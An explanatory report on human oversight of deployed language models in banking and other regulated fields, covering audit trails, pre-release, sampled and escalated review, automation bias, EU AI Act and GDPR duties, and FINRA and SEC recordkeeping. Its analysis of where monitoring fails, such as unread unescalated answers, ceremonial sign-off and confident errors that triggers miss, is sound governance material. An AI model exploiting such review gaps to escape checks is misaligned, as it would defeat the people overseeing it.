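# Human oversight of deployed language models in regulated domains: audit records and review capacity

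## What human oversight of a deployed language model involves

Human oversight of a deployed language model means that people monitor what the model produces in everyday use and step in when something goes wrong. A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Banks, hospitals, insurers and public bodies now use these models to answer customers, draft medical notes and prepare decisions, mostly under rules that call for a person to supervise the results. Each organisation therefore has to work out what it must record about that supervision and whether it has enough qualified people to do it as the number of queries grows.

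*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberately monitoring how a system runs and what it outputs, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

### A mortgage assistant and a late complaint

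*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case that raises most of the difficulties of oversight. A retail bank adds an assistant called BankGPT to its website and app to answer mortgage questions. The assistant explains products, estimates what a customer can afford and routes people to staff, while human loan officers keep formal authority over lending. After a model risk committee approves an outside company's base model and the training data, the bank's technical team fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. Engineers then write prompt templates, which are standing instructions sent with each customer's question. They also connect the model to the catalogue of current rates, add filters against clearly inappropriate content, and switch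 the assistant on for some customers.

Months later, a branch loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer had followed the assistant's guidance, but the underwriters, who assess the risk of a loan, then said the recommended mortgage did not suit the customer's income and risk profile. Risk and compliance staff must find out which version of the model was running in that channel at the time, which prompt template and settings were active, who had approved the release, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. According to Ojewale and colleagues, in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads.

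The bank's underwriters reviewed the customer's case and found the problem, but they were checking a loan. Nobody at the bank had read the advice before the customer acted on it. This is common with generative AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that companies offering chat assistants warn of mistakes and recommend that users check important information themselves. With a mortgage, this leaves the checking to a customer who asked because they didn't know the answer.

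The investigators lack an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the model did, what a person did about it, and on whose authority. The idea is much older than language models. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an audit trail as a chronological record that lets someone reconstruct the activities around an operation from start to result. Ojewale and colleagues add human decisions to the technical events, so that an approval or a waiver of a normal control, and the reason for it, are recorded in the same sequence as the model version concerned.

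### What a person can do, and when

An intervention is any act by which a human supervisor approves, edits, rejects, overrides or stops a model's output or action. Gaube and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for what people do once monitoring has revealed a risk. The definition here includes approval because, where the bank requires it, nothing goes out without it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate and a power of veto to a switch. The process waits at a gate until somebody opens it, whereas a process with a switch keeps running until somebody acts. If the reviewer is off sick, answers that need approval pile up, while those subject only to a veto go out unread.

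In pre-release review, a person approves an output before it takes effect. If a loan officer had read BankGPT's recommendation first, the officer could have replaced it before the customer saw it. This works only if the reviewer notices the fault, and some faults are very hard to notice in a single answer. A slight bias towards expensive products, or against one group of applicants, may appear only when someone examines thousands of answers together.

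After-the-fact review means a person checks an output once it has taken effect. In the study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors read students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers. Such a reviewer can discover a mistake and may be able to arrange a remedy, but cannot prevent the output's original effect. Baum and Laux explain that the reviewer can change the system's later behaviour by adjusting settings or prompting a retraining. If the bank held back a day's answers and released them after an evening check, that would still be pre-release review despite the delay, because the answers would not yet have taken effect.

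Auditors have long made the same distinction, between preventive and detective controls. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office tells federal managers to prioritize preventive controls. Following this advice is burdensome for a language model, because a human reader has to review the output before it is released.

Sampled review takes less of reviewers' time because people check only a chosen fraction of outputs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives 10% of decision logs as an example rate in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) and says the sample should include different kinds of outcome. If a badly written prompt template spoils many of BankGPT's answers, a 10% sample will probably include one before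 long, and the bank can correct the template for later users, but a one-off mistake has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. Checking before release prevents harm only from the sampled outputs, and checking after release can only prevent the same mistakes from recurring.

Escalation sends an output to a person when a rule or a model marks it as needing review. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, gives an example in which software compares an answer with a library of guidelines and finds support for three of its four claims, a score of 0.75. The organisation's threshold is 0.85, so the answer goes to a reviewer. Escalation can prevent harm if the software holds the answer until the reviewer decides. Otherwise, the reviewer can only discover the error after the answer has gone out. Escalation also misses any error that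 the rule or model does not mark. Customers can sometimes ask for a person themselves. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA, 2024) expects banks in the early stage of customer-facing generative AI to let customers opt out and request human intervention, as far as practicable. This helps customers who suspect something is wrong, but BankGPT's customer had no reason to suspect it.

Oversight also includes the power to stop the system altogether. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt everything without fear of reprisal. A halt prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones, and someone must first find a reason to order it. BankGPT's engineers could presumably have switched the assistant off in minutes, but the complaint took months to arrive.

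*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining these forms of oversight according to what is at stake, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, live monitoring of ordinary operation, and a review of overall performance before anyone approves the system. It also warns that reviewing aggregate performance scales well but detects individual harm late. At the bank, the assistant might quote current rates without a check, while a loan officer approves any recommendation of a particular mortgage.

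### Substantive review and formal sign-off

All of this assumes that the reviewer examines the output before approving it. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish substantive review, in which a person questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning behind an output, from ceremonial review, which amounts to a signature. They report that the literature repeatedly warns that substantive review can become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the text reads smoothly, and language models write smoothly whether or not they are right.

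Data protection authorities have long been wary of treating a person's sign-off as proof of oversight. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes 2018 EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies a machine's result and has no actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Baum and Laux reach a similar view by analysing causation. They argue that a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is a necessary part of the process but not an overseer. They also argue that a well-prepared monitor with an effective veto may protect people better than compulsory approval does, which seems right wherever approvals come too fast for anyone to think.

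When human oversight fails, the cause is often organisational rather than individual laziness. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Polish employment offices where, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and treats them as a failure of organisational control.

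Even reviewers with time and authority are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when their own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. This bias leads people to miss problems that the machine fails to flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions despite better evidence (errors of commission).

The psychologist Linda Skitka drew that distinction in her research on flight automation and measured both kinds of error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, some of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their other instruments were always right. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, against 0.18 for students without an aid. On six other occasions the aid gave an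 instruction that the instruments contradicted, and they followed it 3.92 times on average. They still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, which is why organisations buy such aids. The problem is the minority of cases where the machine is wrong, which are the cases a reviewer is there to catch. These results come from students in a simulator rather than loan officers, but a later review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the related problem of complacency in experts as well as novices, especially when other tasks competed for their attention, and found that simple practice did not cure it.

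### Three uses of a record

If the bank had kept an audit trail, its investigators could reconstruct this single case by selecting every event for the mortgage assistant around the date of the advice. They could see the model version, the prompt template, which customers had access, and who approved the release and why. As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, the trail establishes the order of events but does not explain them. The bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got that answer.

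A regulator may instead ask for proof that supervision took place. The bank then needs evidence that a named person with the right authority reviewed the outputs that its own rules, or a law such as the EU's AI Act, required someone to review. A list of approvals with names and times is only partial evidence, because a careful reading and a reflexive click can leave the same entry. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. They add that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. Forty approvals in two minutes would suggest inattention, but one quick approval might come from an officer who already knew the answer.

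Measuring whether supervision works requires different data. The EDPS checklist proposes tracking how often reviewers detect errors and how often they override the system. An override rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading. A high rate can also indicate a problem, since EDPS treats frequent, necessary intervention as a sign that the system was not fit for use. Distinguishing these possibilities requires cases where the right answer is known. The checklist therefore includes planting simulated anomalies in the reviewers' work, where this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and how fast they respond. It also includes testing operators' decisions without the machine's help. Logging ordinary work doesn't produce these test results, so a bank could have a perfect reconstruction of every case and still lack them. Which fields each entry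 needs depends on which of these uses the bank has in mind.

### Ten thousand outputs a day

Suppose BankGPT gives 10,000 answers a day and a competent reader needs three minutes for each. Reading them all would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people spending eight hours a day on nothing else. The EDPS checklist's "4 eyes principle" requires more than one person to check high-stakes decisions, and applying it to every answer would double the staff needed. If the bank instead told ten reviewers to read everything, they would have about 29 seconds per answer, which is too little for substantive review, and they would end up just signing off. Models that carry out long tasks are even harder to oversee because one request can set off many actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each such action impossible by construction.

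If the bank instead escalates 2% of the answers, reviewers receive 200 a day and the other 9,800 go out without a human reading them. Reviewing the 200 takes 600 minutes, or ten hours, which two people can manage with time left over for hard cases. This is why nearly every large deployment ends up selecting which answers to review.

How much that matters depends on how well the answers are selected for review. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 answers are wrong. If the rule that picks the 200 for review catches 70 of them, more than a third of the answers reviewers open need correcting, and 30 wrong answers still reach customers. If the rule does no better than chance, it catches about two, and about 98 reach customers. The bank cannot tell which case it is in from the escalated answers alone, because the errors it missed are all in answers that nobody reviewed.

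There is reason to expect bad mortgage advice among the unescalated answers. BankGPT's filters blocked clearly inappropriate content, which does not include a polite, well-written recommendation of the wrong product. Another common trigger for escalation is disagreement among several answers the model gives to the same question, but Chaturvedi and colleagues note that this method cannot catch errors the model makes confidently and consistently. Finding those errors requires someone to read answers that no rule has marked. Reading a random 1% of the unescalated answers, or 98 a day, would take about five more hours a day. With 30 errors among the 9,800, a reader who recognised every error would find one about every three days.

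## What EU law requires to be logged and overseen

Two EU laws affect how a bank supervises a system like BankGPT. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets logging and human oversight duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that a machine makes about a person without real human involvement.

The GDPR applies today. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, but its logging and oversight duties have not yet taken effect. In July 2026, days before most of them were due to begin, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A bank designing a system now still needs to know these duties, because they may begin to apply while the system is in use.

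### When a language model becomes part of a high-risk system

The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so the same language model can be part of a high-risk system in one department of a bank and an ordinary system in another. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

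A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, hiring, eligibility for public benefits, and pricing in life and health insurance. It may also be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

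Suppose a bank has a language model read applicants' payslips and bank statements and rate how likely each person is to repay. Annex III covers evaluating people's creditworthiness, so this system is high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Annex III does not cover an assistant that only explains the difference between fixed and variable rates, although a wrong answer could cost a customer money. Transparency rules still require the bank to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the EU mostly did not postpone those rules.

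BankGPT is harder to classify because it estimates what a customer can afford. If the bank offers BankGPT to customers as a rough calculator, the bank has a good argument that the system is not high-risk. That argument fails if loan officers use the estimate to sort applications, because the bank is then evaluating creditworthiness.

The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task like sorting incoming documents. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before release. Systems that profile people (automatically evaluate their characteristics or behaviour) are never exempt, so the bank could not rely on the exemption for a model that rates applicants.

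The Act divides duties between two roles. The provider builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring product is normally only the deployer. A bank that builds its own system on an outside company's model, as BankGPT's owner did, is both provider and deployer. A bank can also become a provider unintentionally if it starts using a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants.

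In that last case, the Act as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the chatbot's original supplier to hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A bank therefore has reason to read the supplier's terms before it repurposes a chatbot.

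### Recording events and keeping the logs

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must build in this capability. The logging must be able to capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

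For most systems, the article does not list the fields that must be logged. It does not mention prompts, answers or model versions, so each provider must work out which events are relevant. A change of model version in a credit-rating system is surely relevant, because it could alter the ratings of every later applicant.

In its non-binding guide to records, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests how providers can decide what to log. For each measure in its risk-management file, the provider decides whether it needs evidence that a particular event took place and, if so, designs a record for that event. The fields AESIA considers common include the time of each action, the user's identity, the model version and its settings, the source of the input, and the output.

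Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a vendor hosts the model, stores the logs on its own servers and gives a bank no access, the bank's duty does not cover those logs, and the bank may have nothing to examine after a complaint. The bank can avoid this by securing access to the logs in its contract with the vendor.

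The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for mortgage advice. BankGPT's customer complained months after receiving the advice, and a bank that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed could easily have lost the evidence by then. Because people pay off mortgages over decades, the requirement to keep logs for an appropriate period suggests keeping them longer, although data protection law limits how long a bank may keep personal data.

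Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, so that law will usually determine how long they keep them in practice. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a financial institution that follows that law's internal governance rules is also considered to have met the deployer's duty to monitor the system. This covers only the monitoring duty, so the institution must still assign competent people to oversee the system.

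| Subject | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Event logging (Article 12) | Build in automatic recording of relevant events | None under this article |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Build in oversight tools, or specify measures for the deployer | Assign competent overseers and carry out the specified measures |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
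| Monitoring in use (Articles 72 and 26) | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale | Monitor operation, report risks and serious incidents, suspend use if the system may present a risk |

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

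Awareness did not stop Skitka's students from following most of their computer aid's wrong instructions. A provider could probably meet the wording of this clause with training material and an on-screen warning, neither of which would show whether a loan officer catches errors. AESIA (2025) goes further in a companion guide on oversight, which is also non-binding, and recommends a "forced error mode" in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether its users trust it too much.

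The Act does not require anyone to read every output. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. AESIA comments that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. A deployer could therefore comply with a mix of sampled review and escalation, provided the oversight is effective.

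Article 14 makes pre-release review compulsory in every case only for remote biometric identification systems, and even then with an exemption. These systems recognise people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

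Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to act, and must give them "the necessary support". The 2026 amendment left this duty unchanged but relaxed a more general one. Organisations that use any kind of AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

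Neither article sets the number of overseers a deployer needs, the time they should spend on a case or the largest acceptable backlog, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with 29 seconds for each answer lacks the necessary support. That argument seems sound, but it would have to rest on the Act's general wording because the Act gives no figure.

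### Does the Act require a record of each intervention?

Suppose the bank's credit-rating model marks an applicant as a poor risk, but a loan officer disagrees and approves the loan. The Act clearly requires that the officer be able to override the model, but it is much less clear whether anyone must record the override.

For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 26 also requires each use of a system that identifies people from earlier recordings to be documented in the police file. No similar list of required log contents exists for credit scoring, hiring or any other high-risk use.

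On a narrow reading, the legislators wrote a clause that names human verifiers and applied it to one kind of system, so they presumably did not mean to impose the same duty on all the others. The rest of the wording fits this reading. Article 12 concerns events that the system records automatically, and the duty to keep records covers only the logs "automatically generated by that high-risk AI system". If the loan officer overrides the rating by typing a different decision into the bank's separate lending software, the credit-rating system may have no event to log. Article 14, which gives the officer the power to override, does not require anything to be written down.

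The broad reading is that the general logging duty covers overrides, because the system must be able to record events relevant to monitoring its operation and identifying risks, and an override is one of the best signs that something may be wrong. If officers reversed 30 of the model's ratings in a week after reversing two the week before, both the bank and the provider would want to know, and they could not learn this from a log without overrides. The biometric list also opens with the words "at a minimum", so it can be read as adding minimum requirements for especially intrusive systems without narrowing the general duty.

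*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) defends a version of the broad reading. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check or decide. It proposes a minimum set of additional records, including transfers of authority, when someone exercised oversight, attempts to correct a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. It illustrates them with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot. These examples show why such records would be useful, but they are weaker evidence that Article 12 already requires them, since one is fictional and the other arose under Canadian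 law.

AESIA's sample records differ in how much detail they include about human intervention. Its sample for a system that helps decide staff promotions includes who performed each action, the assessors' comments, the decision and its justification, which together form a full record of human intervention. The sample for an automatic insulin pump consists mostly of doses, glucose levels and alerts. It includes a doctor's change to the prescribed dose as an event, but not the doctor's name or reasons. AESIA seems to treat the contents as depending on the system's purpose, as Article 12 does.

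The narrow reading fits the Act's text better. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not explicitly require a record of each intervention with a name, a decision and a reason. The broad reading is strongest when the intervention happens inside the system. Pressing an override button built by the provider, for example, is an event in the system's operation, and it would be hard to justify leaving it out of a log designed for monitoring. The broad reading is weakest for reviews done outside the system, such as a supervisor reading a sample of last week's ratings in a spreadsheet.

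Even the biometric clause requires less than an investigator would want. The log must include the names of the people who verified a match, but not what each concluded or why. Because the clause refers to the verifiers required by the two-person rule, it is also unclear what the log must contain when a police force is exempt from that rule.

No court is likely to rule on the question before the duties apply. The Commission may answer it sooner in the guidelines that the Act requires on Articles 8 to 15 and, since the 2026 amendment, Article 26. Until then, an organisation that records only what the Act expressly lists may be unable to prove to a regulator that its oversight was effective.

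### What the logging standards add

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. Following them is voluntary. But once the EU publishes a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

Two standards cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how to design logs for AI systems. EN 18229-1 is a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. It refers to the international standard and connects it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour under a 1991 agreement that prevents the international and European bodies from developing the same standard twice.

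VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the drafts as of December 2025. Under the ISO/IEC draft, three kinds of activity trigger logging: routine operation, automated monitoring, and human oversight, meaning interventions by users or operators. The third trigger goes beyond the wording of Article 12, which mentions human interventions only in its biometric clause. If the final text keeps this trigger, providers who follow the standard will routinely log interventions, and the broad reading may prevail in practice without any court adopting it.

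The information to be logged is less helpful. According to VDE, it is largely technical, such as error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, escalations and recovery steps. It also includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Such a log could show which user intervened at 14:02 but not what they changed, what evidence they had looked at or whether they had the authority to intervene. The draft includes a sample data structure but does not require a fixed format, so two providers could both follow the draft and produce logs that an auditor cannot easily compare.

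EN 18229-1 is closer to the Act. Under its draft, providers would identify the events worth logging through risk management, specify events for the deployer's monitoring, and explain logging in the instructions for use. The draft also has separate provisions for remote biometric identification.

Neither standard was final in June 2026. National standards bodies voted on the draft international standard between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025, cover). Smith reported that by 5 June 2026 the international standard had reached the final draft stage, the last before publication. The European standard was still at the enquiry stage, in which national bodies comment on a draft. The presumption of compliance depends on the European standard, so providers could not yet rely on either standard for legal protection.

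### The postponed dates and systems already in use

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the dates on which Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 begin to apply but left their text unchanged. For the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, they apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original Act provided. For AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later.

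Makers of regulated products may also have lighter duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify cases in which product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These articles cover logging, oversight design and the provider's retention of logs. A hospital that uses such a product would still have to assign competent overseers, because that duty falls under Article 26.

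The high-risk rules apply to a system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a company starts selling a credit-rating system in November 2027 and a competitor releases a nearly identical one in January 2028. The competitor must meet all the requirements, but the first company is exempt as long as it does not significantly change the design. It can also sell copies to new customers, because the date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

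How long this exemption lasts for a language model depends on what counts as a significant change. The preamble to the original Act equates this with a substantial modification, defined as a change that was not foreseen in the provider's initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system may never have had such an assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to it. Replacing the underlying model would probably count, fixing a typo in a prompt template would not, and fine-tuning on another year of customer data is a borderline case. Vendors of hosted models also retire old versions, so many banks will be unable to keep a design unchanged for long.

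In the regulation's preamble, the European Union gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance were all late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The EU judged that keeping the original date did not justify the added costs. This reasoning has some merit, because a provider that built its logs in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them once the standards appeared, and some companies would have needed an assessment that nobody could yet carry out.

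Because of the delay, someone whose loan or job application a model rates in 2027 will have no assurance under the Act that the system keeps logs or that a competent person oversees it. The official reasons for the delay are stronger for some duties than for others. Deployers do not need a logging standard to assign trained overseers with real authority, and they could have begun doing so in August 2026, at least for systems whose providers had already specified oversight measures.

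The rule for existing systems also gives companies a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid improvements large enough to count as a new design. Defenders of the rule can answer that applying new design rules to old products is expensive and that providers need to know what they can keep selling. That answer is more convincing for a medical scanner that a hospital keeps for 15 years than for software that its maker updates every few months.

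### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

While the AI Act's duties are on hold, the GDPR already limits which decisions a bank can fully automate, whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

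Whether the rule applies therefore depends on the word "solely". Under the 2018 EU guidelines, which rule out fabricated human involvement, oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also state that organisations should record how much human involvement a process includes, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment. This record is written in advance and describes the process as a whole, so it does not log each intervention.

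The EU Court of Justice ruled on the scope of Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, Case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender rejected a loan applicant after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but refused to disclose the weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

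The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would not have made the decision, or from the lender, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

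After this ruling, a score can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off on the final decision. The test is how heavily that decision depends on the score, but the Court set no threshold, and the facts before it were extreme. If a lender's officers refuse 95% of applicants with poor scores, they might be drawing strongly on the score, or they might be examining each file properly and finding that the score is usually right. To show that its officers really decide, the lender would need evidence of what else they considered and of cases in which they departed from the score. The GDPR does not prescribe a log of interventions, but it requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and such a log is an obvious way to do so.

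Whether a refusal is solely automated also depends on when a person reviews it. If an officer with real authority examines the application before the bank refuses it, the refusal is not solely automated. A review that happens only after the customer protests is one of the safeguards the GDPR requires for solely automated decisions, and the refusal still was one when it took effect. If a bank lets a model decide loan applications and has people check 10% of them before release, the other 90% are still solely automated decisions, and the bank needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify them.

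The SCHUFA ruling concerned a numerical score, so it is uncertain how it applies to text. Suppose a language model summarises each loan application and ends with "does not appear suitable", and underwriters reject nearly every applicant who receives that phrase. The Court read "decision" broadly, to include acts that affect a person in many ways, so its reasoning ought to extend to the summary. A summary that makes no recommendation but omits the one fact in the applicant's favour is harder to classify. The underwriter would then be making a genuine decision, but from information the model had selected, and neither the judgment nor the guidelines explain how to treat that.

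## What financial regulators require

US securities rules require a record of human intervention for much of what a broker-dealer writes to its customers, while the EU's AI Act does not clearly require a record of each intervention. A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account. The US requirement existed before language models could write these communications. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, regulates broker-dealers and writes many of their rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and has rules of its own.

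These rules do not cover BankGPT, because a mortgage is not a security. They would apply if the bank's brokerage arm used a similar assistant to answer questions about funds and bonds. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) repeats that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

### What a record of a reviewed message must show

FINRA's rule *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to review its correspondence with customers and its internal messages about its securities business. The reviewer must be a registered principal, meaning a supervisor who has qualified and registered for that role. The firm must have written evidence that clearly identifies the reviewer, the message, the date of the review and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue the reviewer found. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient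 review".

Suppose a broker emails a customer that a bond fund cannot lose money. The record must show which principal reviewed the email, when, and that the principal made the broker send a correction. If an email raises no issue, the record needs only the reviewer, the message and the date. It need not show how long the principal spent on the email, what else the principal consulted or why the email seemed acceptable, so it may not reveal that the principal only skimmed the message.

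A firm's records must also show the names of the people who prepared and reviewed outgoing correspondence. This is harder when an AI assistant answers a customer directly than when a broker writes an email, because no person prepared the assistant's answer. The firm could name the employee who runs the assistant or the one who approved its prompt template, but the rule does not specify which.

Firms must record everyone they designate as a supervisor, with the dates, and keep that record for at least three years. According to FINRA's *Supervision* page, a firm's written procedures should also describe who is responsible for each review. An investigator can therefore check whether the person who reviewed a message had the authority to do so at the time. Supervisors generally may not review their own work or report to the people they supervise, and a firm too small to follow this rule must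 document why.

A principal may delegate parts of the review to unregistered people, but remains responsible for it and must have enough evidence to show overall control. The rule provides only for delegation to "persons", so a firm probably cannot treat message-screening software as a delegate, only as a supervisory tool. FINRA accepts generative AI in that role, provided the firm vets, tests and monitors it.

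### When a firm may review only some of its messages

Rule 3110 allows a principal to review transactions and correspondence selectively. A firm may skip detailed review of every transaction if it has a reasonably designed system for focusing on the areas with the most violations and the greatest risks. For correspondence, the firm must always have procedures to identify and handle customer complaints, instructions, matters involving customers' money and securities, and any other subject that the law requires it to review. It decides how much other correspondence to review based on risk.

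A firm that does not review all correspondence before sending it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and use surveillance and follow-up to make sure staff follow them. The rule sets no sampling rate. It also gives no test for "reasonably designed", so a firm may use a system for years before learning that an examiner considers it inadequate.

An assistant that answers customers one at a time will often produce correspondence, so the firm can already combine sampled review with escalation. But it can't rely on random sampling alone to find the subjects that require review. If 40 of a day's 10,000 conversations contain complaints, a random 1% sample will probably include none of them. The firm needs a way to find complaints across all 10,000 conversations, and it must be able to show that it works.

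FINRA's rule also comes closer than the AI Act to requiring that reviewers have enough time. Before a firm puts one principal in charge of two or more of its supervisory offices, it must consider whether that person has "the capacity and time" to supervise each of them and document why the arrangement is reasonable. The provision applies to offices rather than messages and sets no maximum workload. Still, a firm that made one principal responsible for thousands of model-written answers a day would struggle to explain why it did not need to consider that person's capacity and time too.

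### How long firms must keep the records, and in what form

SEC Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires firms to keep the communications they send and receive about their business for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. Firms must also keep "any approvals" of those communications, such as a principal's approval of an advertisement. They must keep each version of their supervisory manual until three years after they stop using it, which lets an investigator judge a review by the procedures in force at the time.

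The SEC allows firms to store these records electronically in either a format that nobody can rewrite or erase or a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The audit trail must identify the person who made each change or deletion, where applicable, and contain enough information to recreate the original record. When the SEC introduced the audit-trail option, it said that many firms could meet it with the recordkeeping systems they already used for business.

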